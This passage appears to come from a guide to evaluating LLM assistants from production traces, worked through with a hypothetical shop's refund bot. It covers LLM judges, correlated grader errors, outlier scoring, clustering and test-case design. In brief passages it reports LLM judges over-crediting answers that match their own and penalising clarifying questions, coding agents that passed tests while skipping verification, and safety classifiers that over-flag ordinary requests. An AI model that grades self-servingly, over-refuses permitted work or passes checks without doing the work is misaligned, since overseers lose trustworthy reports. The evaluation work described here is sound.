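The third comparison is between an LLM judge and a person who grades the same trace. hamel.dev recommends inspecting a few of these disagreements by hand before running software that tunes the judge's prompt. The judge may lack a document it needs, its instructions may be vague, or the human label may be wrong. Tuning the prompt won't fix a wrong label. Another common mistake is to give one judge too many kinds of error to look for. A judge is easier to correct if it checks only one thing, such as whether the assistant passed the customer to a human when the policy required it, than if it grades overall quality.

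People also need to read traces that the judge passed. Suppose the shop's judge catches 80% of failures and correctly passes 95% of good conversations. In a month with 2,000 failures and 48,000 good conversations, it flags 1,600 failures and 2,400 good conversations. A person who reads only the flagged traces will find false alarms but none of the 400 failures the judge missed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that LLM judges consistently picked a winner between two replies even when people were divided, so a firm verdict from a judge doesn't mean that the case is clear. In some cases, the judges penalised a model for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. If a customer with two open orders asks whether they can "send it back", a judge might mark down an assistant for asking which order they mean.

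### Sorting the disagreements

Once the team has a list of disputed traces, it has to work out why the graders disagreed. Zhang and colleagues studied two collections in which several annotators compared the same pairs of replies. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The most common cause was the length of the replies, which contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements they examined. Ambiguous requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, to 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes. Taste probably matters less at the shop, where annotators check replies against a policy, but it will still cause some disagreements.

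For an evaluation set, four causes are worth separating because each needs a different response.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | The annotator withdraws the verdict on a second look | Correct the label |
| Unclear rule | Each verdict follows from a reasonable reading of the rule | Amend the rule and relabel the affected traces |
| Difference of values | The annotators agree on the facts and the rule but want different replies | Let the product's owner decide, or accept both replies, and keep the individual verdicts |
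| Hard input | The annotators are unsure, or each has missed part of a complicated request | Work out the answer with an expert, then write a case |

*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a systematic way to find annotator errors. Annotators explain each label they give, then judge all the explanations, including their own, in a second round. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still considers their explanation valid. The shop could do this informally by asking both annotators to write a sentence explaining their label for each disputed trace and reconsider that explanation a day later.

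If both annotators stand by their verdicts, hamel.dev suggests asking which part of the rule caused the disagreement and what wording would make the next decision clear. For example, one of the shop's annotators might count the 14-day refund window from the order date and the other from the delivery date. The team then adds the missing definition and relabels the traces it affects. If the annotators still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason.

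Annotators can also disagree because they value different things. An assistant might correctly refuse a late refund request in two short sentences, which one annotator finds efficient and another finds cold. Neither has misread anything, and longer guidelines won't necessarily resolve the disagreement.

Hard inputs are the best source of new cases. For example, a customer may want to return one damaged item from a discounted bundle partly paid for with a gift card. If trained staff calculate different refund amounts, the case will probably be hard for the assistant too. If the assistant fails it, the case belongs in the capability set.

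Sorting disagreements by cause takes judgement. When three of the *Diverging Preferences* researchers independently assigned causes to the same disputed pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Xu and Jurgens add that the causes interact, since the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. For example, annotators who disagree on "Is this reply helpful?" may all agree on "Does this reply give the right refund amount?"

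### Whether to keep one label or several

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreements that remain after this process. The traditional view is that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise. A team can remove the noise by majority vote, discussion, or a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and infers the most likely true label.

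Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement among annotators often comes from real ambiguity in the item. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later found that annotators remained divided about whether one sentence follows from another even as the number of ratings grew. If the disagreement came only from random mistakes, more ratings should have made one answer stand out. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank argued that assuming a single truth affects every stage of machine learning, including evaluation.

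In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) treat preserving disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because a majority label erases the views of minorities. They accept that some situations require one decision, and their example is a court that issues a single binding ruling and also publishes the dissenting opinions.

Much of the dispute is about whether an answer exists independently of the person giving it. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale from objective ones such as counting words, where disagreement means somebody made a mistake, to subjective ones such as identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own experience and beliefs. They warn against forcing agreement on subjective tasks, and retell the story of researchers whose efforts to get consistent labels for television violence put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in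 the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Most of the shop's cases are close to objective, like counting words. The refund window is 14 days whatever an annotator thinks, so it would be wrong to settle a disagreement about it by majority vote or to keep both answers. For tone, the team loses information if it stores only the winning verdict. If six of ten reviewers accept a reply, a new version that fails the case may be no worse than the old one, so the case doesn't belong in a regression set, where the pass rate should be near 100%.

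A reasonable compromise is to store the final verdict along with each annotator's verdict and reasons. This takes little extra work when several people have already labelled the trace, but collecting several verdicts on every trace takes a lot of work. Three employees of the shop can disagree at length and still not represent its customers, which is why Xu and colleagues recommend choosing annotators who reflect the population the system serves.

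### When graders share a mistake

The main weakness of all these methods is that graders who make the same mistake agree. Suppose each of three graders misses 10% of the shop's 2,000 monthly failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same failure only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, or two failures a month. If they share the same blind spot, they all miss the same 200 failures, and none of those failures produces a disagreement. Each grader's error rate is 10% in both cases.

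For two graders, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the graders' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each grader is wrong on 10% of cases, both are wrong on 1% of cases when ρ is 0, 3.7% when ρ is 0.3, and 10% when ρ is 1.

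Graders can share a mistake because they learned it in training or because they read the same documents. When the shop's old refund policy was still in its search index, every model that looked up the policy there could have approved a refund on day 20. Giving the grader the current policy from a separate source would have helped, but adding another company's model would not have.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

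In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used some models to grade others, the graders gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

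Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges together provided about as much information as two independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Groups of human annotators provided roughly twice as many independent votes as the LLM judges, though Kohli had to estimate that figure from pooled labels.

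Newer models still fail on some of the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. That was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so a team that measures only those correlations will underestimate how often all its models fail together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so when every model fails a case, the team should check the case as well as the models.

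Choosing models from different families may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher.

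By the formula, if two graders are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one grader's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.9%. A team choosing a second grader should therefore look at its accuracy first.

Correlated errors harm majority voting more than they harm the search for hard cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in about 90% of the majority's mistakes, some model gave the right answer. Kohli's figures are similar. The panel's majority was wrong on about 280 sentence pairs, and at least one judge dissented on about 251 of them. A person who reviewed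 the split votes could have caught those mistakes.

A team can find some of the remaining mistakes by checking whether its graders contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if the team doesn't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. This check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't reveal an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

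The shop could ask its judges in separate runs whether a reply follows the refund policy and whether it breaks the policy. Judges with the old policy would pass this check, since they would consistently approve the refund on day 20. The random sample that the team already reads can reveal such mistakes, because it includes traces on which all the graders agreed. If unanimous verdicts at the shop were wrong as often as Kohli's, a person who read 50 of them would find four or five mistakes.

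## Finding outliers and underrepresented topics

Unlike complaints and disagreements, text comparison lets a team choose traces before anyone has judged them. A trace unlike every stored case may contain a request that nobody thought to test, and a topic that makes up a fifth of the traffic but only a tenth of the cases is underrepresented. To find either, the team needs a way to measure how similar two pieces of text are.

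### Embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can compare two texts by treating their lists as points in space and measuring the distance between them. "Can I return these shoes?" and "How do I send my trainers back?" have few words in common, but a good embedding places them close together.

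*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) describes how these methods developed. Early programs counted how often each word occurred, which ignored word order and treated "shoes" and "trainers" as unrelated. Word2Vec, published in 2013, gave each word a list of numbers, but "order" got the same list in "my order is late" and "in order to get a refund". Later models such as BERT and GPT compute each word's list from the words around it. A program can then average these lists into one for the whole text.

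The team has to choose which text to embed, and the whole trace is usually a poor choice. An agent's trace on a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) embeds a language model's summary of each conversation, so that conversations with the same content but a different structure end up close together. But a summary such as "customer asks about a return" may omit the detail that made the request hard.

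For an assistant that uses tools, the team can embed a record of its actions. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) does this with coding agents to pick a small group of benchmark tasks that represents the range of their behaviour. At the shop, the embeddings could separate two similar refund requests if the assistant looked up the order in one and guessed in the other.

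### Scoring a single trace

With embeddings, the team can calculate an outlier score for each new trace:

1. Embed every case in the evaluation set and the new trace, using the same model and the same kind of summary.
2. Measure the distance from the trace to each case.
3. Take the *k* nearest cases and average their distances.
4. Repeat for the other traces and read those with the highest scores.

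As a formula, the score of a trace *x* is

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*(*x*, *c*ᵢ)

where *d* is the distance and the sum runs over the *k* nearest cases. Suppose *k* is 3. A question about returning shoes might lie 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its nearest cases, for a score of 0.3. A question about a gift card, which no case covers, might lie 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 from its nearest cases and score 0.9.

Researchers developed this kind of score mostly on images. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses the average distance to the *k* nearest neighbours, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses only the distance to the *k*th neighbour and treats an input as an outlier if that distance is above a threshold. A team that can read 20 traces a week doesn't need a threshold, because it can read the 20 with the highest scores.

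The choice of *k* affects which traces score high. If *k* is 1, a single odd case in the set gives every similar trace a low score. If *k* is 10 and the set has only five cases about payment, at least half the neighbours of any payment question come from other topics, so even a routine one scores fairly high. A large *k* therefore suits a team that wants to find thinly covered topics as well as new ones.

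Elaborate outlier detectors may not be worth the trouble. Xiao and Fan compared detectors on news, social media posts and scientific text, and found that neural-network detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance when the embeddings came from language models. Embedding quality had a large effect, so trying different embedding models is a sensible first experiment for a team that has time.

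### Length, retries, latency and tool calls

Some useful signals don't require embeddings. A customer who sends 25 messages may be repeating a question that the assistant keeps misunderstanding. Retries show that a command failed or that somebody tried again. High latency (a long wait for a reply) may come from an assistant that searches repeatedly and finds nothing. A large number of tool calls can indicate a loop. If a customer asked about an order and the assistant made no tool calls, it can't have looked the order up.

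Some evidence suggests that such signals point to failures. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection* cites a comparison of coding agents' runs in which longer and more variable runs were often associated with failure. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), a page on hamel.dev, recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week between larger reviews, focusing on very long conversations, repeated retries and traces that automated monitoring has flagged.

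But Husain and Shankar warn that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. A conversation may be slow because the courier's website was slow that afternoon. It may be long because the assistant needed eight tool calls to refund part of a bundle correctly, while a question about opening hours needs none. The team will get fewer false alarms if it looks for the longest and slowest conversations within each topic instead of across all traffic.

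### Unlike the set or unlike other traffic

The outlier score finds traces unlike the stored cases, as Tobin recommended. The same formula can also find traces that are unusual for the product, as many monitoring tools do, if the team replaces the stored cases with a random sample of recent traces. Distances to the nearest neighbours shrink as a collection grows, so the team should compare a trace's ranks on the two measures, not its raw scores.

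| | Similar to much of the traffic | Unlike most traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar to stored cases** | A routine question about returning shoes | A threat of legal action, for which the team has already written a case |
| **Unlike stored cases** | A question about a gift card's balance | A request to return a present without the sender finding out |

The gift-card question is the most valuable find in the table, because many customers ask it and no case tests it. A tool that looks only for unusual traffic would miss it. The request about the present may also be worth a test case, since a confirmation email to the sender would be a failure, but it affects few customers.

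### Noisy outliers and ordinary-looking failures

Many outliers are useless, such as blank messages, spam, pasted error logs, test messages from staff, and homework questions from schoolchildren. Suppose the shop's team flags the 500 most unusual conversations in a month, and the assistant fails in 12% of them, three times the normal rate. A reviewer who reads all 500 finds 60 failures and 440 conversations that went fine. The other 1,940 failures are in conversations the team didn't flag.

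This happens because the score doesn't measure failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that distance-based methods test whether an input produces unusual numbers inside a model, although developers want to know whether it comes from a different source than the training data. An input can meet one of these conditions without the other, and some of the resulting errors are unavoidable. Only a few of the dimensions in an embedding help to identify outliers, and a model usually can't isolate those dimensions without examples of the outliers. The distance is an even less direct measure of whether the shop's assistant gave the right answer.

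Small differences are particularly hard to detect. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based methods easily recognise images very unlike the training data but often miss those that are only slightly different. At the shop, refund requests on day 13 and day 15 have nearly identical embeddings but opposite correct answers.

Failures can be common in requests that look routine. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) describes Nurture Boss, whose assistant handles enquiries about renting apartments. The assistant failed 66% of the time when people said things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team found the problem by reading dozens of conversations and writing notes on each. After the team sorted the date errors into types and built tests for them, the success rate rose from 33%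 to 95%.

One bad moment can also go unnoticed in a long trace. *TRACER* (2026) measures uncertainty at each step of a conversation between an agent and a user, and compares ways of combining the steps into one score. Breakdowns came from a few sharp spikes in uncertainty, so a method based on the maximum worked better than adding or multiplying the signals. The shop can likewise use the highest outlier score among a trace's messages. If 19 messages in a conversation each score 0.3 and one scores 1.2, the average is about 0.35, which looks normal, but the maximum of 1.2 puts the trace near the top of the list.

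A run can also succeed despite a poor process. *AgentLens* (2026) examines how coding agents reached solutions that passed their tests. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that 10.7% of the passing runs in that evaluation had a poor process, such as retrying blindly or skipping verification. The shop's assistant may guess a delivery date without checking the courier and happen to be right. Nobody complains and the reply looks normal, but guessing will give another customer the wrong date.

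### Sorting traffic into topics

Single traces can't show which topics the set covers too thinly. For that, the team has to group its traffic. A common method is *k-means clustering*. The program places a chosen number of centres among the embedded conversations, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats until the groups stop changing. (The *k* here is the number of groups, unrelated to the *k* in the outlier score.)

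Anthropic built an early system of this kind, called Clio, to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. The system embeds the answers and groups them with k-means.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
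4. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the time, so the shop can probably afford to group its 50,000.

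The shop could set the number of groups so that each averages about 150 conversations, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues did in their simplified copy of Clio. That gives about 333 groups, which the team could merge into broad topics such as returns and delivery. It should assign the 50 stored cases to these same groups, because if it clustered them separately, the two lists of topics wouldn't match.

Clustering is better for discovering topics than for measuring them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that two runs on the same data produce different groups. Differences between the model's summaries can split one topic across several groups, and clustering can lump small topics together. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

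Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring each topic's share of conversations. The shop could use clustering to list the topics, then have a model assign each conversation to one or more of them. The team needs to check the model's work by hand, especially for small topics. If the classifier recognises 90% of the conversations on a topic and wrongly adds 2% of all the others, a topic with a true share of 5% appears to have 6.4%. A topic with a true share of 0.5% appears to have 2.4%, almost five times its true share.

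If the team asks a model what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong even in the good ones, so Anthropic advises including an option such as "nothing notable" in the question.

### Privacy and small topics

Clio's successors have given outsiders more access and tried to make privacy protection stricter. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some that worked there gave misleading results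 on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. Urania instead uses *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one conversation can only slightly change the probability of a given result. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that private information can leak despite its layers of protection. An outside audit of the data from Anthropic's research programme found no way to identify any user, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

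Such minimums protect people's privacy but reduce coverage, because the small groups that Clio and Urania leave out are often the topics an evaluation set lacks. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists new evaluations among the things the company builds from its usage research, but a group summary isn't a test case, so somebody still has to write the inputs. A shop whose privacy policy allows a few authorised employees to read traces can keep the small groups and write cases directly from the conversations. Anthropic does something similar in safety investigations, where it drops the minimums and restricts who can see the results.

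### Comparing the set with the traffic

Suppose the shop sorts a month of conversations and its 50 stored cases into four topics. The ratio in the table is each topic's share of the set divided by its share of traffic, so a ratio below 1 means the set underrepresents the topic.

| Topic | Share of traffic | Cases | Share of set | Ratio | Contribution to divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
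| Returns | 40% | 25 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.004 |
| Delivery | 35% | 20 | 40% | 1.14 | 0.001 |
| Payment | 20% | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| Gift cards | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.025 |

The last column breaks down the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a single number for how much two distributions differ. If *p* is a topic's share of traffic, *q* is its share of the set and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is

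½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where a term with a share of 0 counts as 0. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the set and the traffic have no topic in common. AgentLens uses the same measure to compare how coding agents divide their work between stages. For the shop, the total is about 0.042 bits, and more than half of it comes from gift cards.

The divergence is close to 0 even though the set has no cases for a topic with 2,500 conversations a month. If the team had drawn its 50 cases at random from the traffic, the divergence would average about 0.01 bits, roughly a quarter of the actual value. The team can use the divergence to track coverage from month to month, and the ratios to find which topics are underrepresented.

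Adding two delivery cases, eight payment cases and three gift-card cases would match the traffic almost exactly. But three cases are too few to measure how well the assistant handles gift cards. If it fails one in five gift-card requests, it has a 51% chance of passing three randomly chosen ones (0.8³). With ten cases, the chance of passing all of them falls to 11%. A minimum number of cases for each topic is therefore more useful than a perfect match, although the overall score will then give gift cards more weight than their share of traffic.

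*How do I approach evaluation when my system handles diverse user queries?* (2025), another page on hamel.dev, recommends letting observed failures guide the set rather than trying to cover every type of query. All requests that involve dates may fail in the same way, whether they concern returns or deliveries. If the assistant answers every gift-card question correctly, adding ten more cases about gift cards won't reveal much. But the team can't observe failures in conversations it hasn't read. A sensible compromise is to use topic shares to decide which traces to read, then write cases based on the failures in those traces.

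A topic's share of traffic can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed one week's conversations and found that elections and voting made up 0.51% of US traffic on Claude.ai. On Election Day the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people asked for information, but on judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. The shop can expect something similar with gift cards after Christmas, so it should measure coverage again before a busy season.

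### Languages and user groups

An evaluation set can match the traffic by topic and still underrepresent some customers. Suppose 2% of the shop's conversations are in Polish and the assistant fails in 15% of them. That makes 150 failures a month, or 7.5% of all failures, but a random sample of 100 traces has a 74% chance of including none of these failures. The team can use *stratified sampling*, which means drawing a fixed number of traces from each group, such as 20 from each language.

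People who speak different languages may ask about different things, so translating the English cases into Polish wouldn't be enough. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care. Real traces are most valuable for the groups that supply the fewest, because synthetic inputs are a weak substitute. According to hamel.dev, language models often write unrealistic samples in languages with little training data, and may misrepresent the circumstances of underrepresented groups.

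Embeddings can also group all the Polish conversations together, whatever their topic. Summarising every conversation in English before embedding it should reduce this. To identify other groups, the shop can use facts it already records, such as the customer's country and whether this is their first order, without guessing at anyone's age or background.

### Finding error-prone groups automatically

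Once the team has groups, it can rank them by how often the assistant fails, which researchers call *slice discovery*. Tamkin and colleagues used a version of it to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. For each Clio group, they compared the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged with a Claude model's separate rating of concern. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), so the groups where they differed were worth examining. The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with a CV and many discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

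The shop could do the same with its LLM judge and a human reviewer, or rank its 333 groups by the judge's failure rate. But some group will always look bad by chance. Even if the true failure rate were 4% in every group and the judge made no mistakes, the worst of 333 groups of 150 conversations would typically have 13 or 14 failures, a rate of about 9%. Before the team writes cases for a group, it should grade new conversations from that group. If the high rate was due to chance, the rate in the new conversations will usually be closer to 4%.

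### Five ways to choose traces

Husain and Shankar list five ways to sample production traces, from most exploratory to most targeted. The examples below apply them to the shop.

| Method | Which traces the team reads | What it misses at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any trace, with equal probability | Rare topics and rare failures |
| Clustering | A few from each group of similar traces | Failures that differ from good replies in one detail, such as day 15 instead of day 13 |
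| Extreme values | The longest, the slowest, those with the most tool calls | Short wrong answers, such as the return-postage mistake |
| Classification | Those that a model flags as likely failures | Failure modes that the model doesn't recognise |
| Feedback | Those with complaints or low ratings | Mistakes that customers don't notice |

Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch, because the random sample is the only one that doesn't depend on a theory about where failures are. Random sampling is also the simplest way to estimate the overall failure rate. If the team finds 4 failures in 100 random traces, the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%.

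But a random sample mostly contains more of what the team has already seen. *Gleaner* (2026), a study of how to sample the logs of large software systems, reports that in one test system, 24.3% of request paths accounted for 82.3% of the traces. Random sampling there would keep many near-duplicates and discard the rare paths.

The chance of missing a topic is easy to calculate. If a topic makes up 0.5% of traffic, each random trace has a 99.5% chance of being about something else, so the chance that 100 traces all miss it is

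0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.61

At the shop, such a topic has 250 conversations a month, and a reviewer who reads 100 random traces will probably see none of them. The team would have to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the assistant fails in a fifth of those conversations, 100 random traces have a 90% chance of including none of the failures.

The solution is to mix the methods. In a batch of 100, the shop might draw 40 traces at random, take 40 from thinly covered topics and languages, and choose 20 by outlier score, complaints or split verdicts. It should record how it chose each trace so that it can calculate the failure rate from only the random ones. A new product needs more exploration, but as the team learns which signals work, it can rely on them more. It can also search directly for a known failure, for instance by looking for the sequence of tool calls that usually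 precedes it.

### When to stop reading

Qualitative researchers stop collecting interviews at *saturation*, when new ones no longer add anything. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) applies this idea to traces. A person first reads at least 30 traces without an agent because, as hamel.dev explains, an agent's early suggestions can bias the reader's judgement. The person writes notes on what went wrong and groups them into failure modes. A coding agent then suggests further failures, as in Shankar's demonstration, and the person accepts or rejects each one. They continue until new traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing the existing ones.

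The recommended pool is about 100 varied traces. That suits a young product that fails often, but 100 random traces from the shop would contain only about four failures, too few to tell whether other kinds remain. A team can also easily declare saturation too early. If one failure in ten were still of an unknown kind, the team would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of reading 20 failures in a row without finding a new kind.

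A formula from statistics gives a better idea of what is left. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

*n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of failures seen so far and *n*₁ is the number of failure modes seen exactly once. Suppose the team has collected 80 failures and 8 of the modes have appeared only once. The estimate is 8/80, or 10%.

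If the team set aside one of the 80 failures at random, there would be a 10% chance that its mode didn't appear among the other 79, because 8 of the 80 failures have a mode that appears only once. The next failure the team reads has nearly the same chance of showing a new mode.

For the shop, 10% of failures is about 200 failures a month of kinds the team has never seen. The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds there are. The 200 could all be one common mistake that the sample missed, or 200 different mistakes that each occur once. The estimate is also rough, since it depends on only eight modes, and could easily be off by several percentage points.

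The estimate depends on how the team defines a failure mode. If the team splits "wrong refund" into "wrong refund on a bundle" and "wrong refund on a gift-card purchase", more modes will appear only once and the estimate will rise, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The team should therefore use the same definitions when it compares estimates from month to month.

The formula also assumes that the 80 failures are a random sample of all failures. If the team found them through complaints, the 10% applies only to reported failures, and the unreported ones could include many unknown kinds. At a failure rate of 4%, collecting 80 failures at random means reading about 2,000 traces. Few teams will read that many in a month, but a team that reads 100 random traces every two weeks will collect them in about nine months, provided the product doesn't change too much.

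## Turning a production failure into a repeatable test

When a reviewer finds a failure in a trace, the team can turn it into a test case and run it on every later version of the assistant. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures. A small set can detect the effects of early changes to a product because those effects tend to be large.

For example, the shop's assistant promised a late refund for trainers that had arrived 20 days earlier, because the search index still held the old 30-day policy page beside the new 14-day one.

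### Saving what the assistant saw

The team first saves everything that could have affected the reply: the customer's messages, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the documents the search returned, the result of each tool call, and the versions of the model and surrounding software. It's best to do this on the day of the review. A month later, the prompt may be different and someone may have cleaned up the search index, so a passing rerun won't show whether the assistant improved or passed because of those changes.

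A fixed date can stop a case from reproducing the failure in later runs. If the case stores an order that arrived on 1 May and the team runs it in December, the order is seven months old, and the assistant will refuse the refund even if it still follows the old 30-day rule. The case should either set the system's clock to the day of the conversation or set the arrival date to 20 days before each run.

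The policy pages are a harder choice because the case can use either the live index or its own frozen copy of both pages. With the live index, the case will pass once the team deletes the old page and fail again if somebody restores it. With the frozen copy, deleting the live page has no effect, and the case tests whether the assistant can pick the current page over an outdated one. That test is useful because old pages will turn up again. The shop can keep both versions of the case, as long as it labels them so that nobody mistakes a failure of the frozen one for a failed deletion.

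### Removing personal data without removing the cause

When traces contain sensitive data, hamel.dev recommends first looking for real conversations the team is allowed to read, such as those from customers who have agreed to share them. The next best option is to work with experts who already have access, followed by redacting or editing traces so that others can see them. Synthetic inputs are the last resort. Redaction tools miss some sensitive data, so a person should check their output and confirm that the edited trace still shows the behaviour the team wants to test.

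A redaction tool might replace both dates in the refund conversation with the word "DATE", and the assistant could then no longer work out that 20 days had passed. To avoid this, the team can use realistic substitutes: move both dates by the same number of days, change the customer's name, and invent an order number in the same format. It should keep any detail that a rule depends on, such as the country if refund windows differ between countries. Someone with access to the original can then run both versions several times and compare how often the assistant fails on each.

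### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

Many failures don't appear on every run. Suppose the search returns both policy pages and the assistant follows the old one in 30% of runs. A single rerun then has a 70% chance of not showing the failure, and a team that reran it only once would probably dismiss the complaint.

If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* runs is

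1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the failure rate. With a rate of 30%, eight runs give a 94.2% chance and nine give 96.0%, so the team needs nine runs to reach 95%. Rarer failures need many more.

| Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

By the same arithmetic, an assistant that still fails 30% of the time after a repair has a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row and a 4% chance of passing nine. The team should also measure the failure rate before changing anything, because a case chosen because it failed once will pass some reruns without any repair.

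### Cutting the input to what matters

The customer's conversation might have 12 messages, ten of them about shoe sizes. A shorter case costs less to run and makes the cause easier to see. The team can remove half the messages, run the rest nine times, and keep the cut if the failure still appears. If all nine runs pass, the removed messages probably helped cause the failure. Perhaps the customer had mentioned "your 30-day returns" early on, and that phrase made the search return the old page.

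Sometimes the length of a session causes the failure. The Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, so a three-message version would have passed every time. The team should keep the full conversation even when it tests with a shortened version.

### Writing the pass rule and choosing a grader

For the late refund, the rule could require that the reply doesn't offer a refund, that it says the refund window is 14 days, and that the database shows no refund afterwards. Without the 14-day condition, an assistant that answers "Hello, how can I help?" would pass.

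Anthropic advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, showed that an agent can do a task correctly and still fail if the task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests check only one location. The shop would make the same mistake if its rule required an offer of store credit that no policy page mentions.

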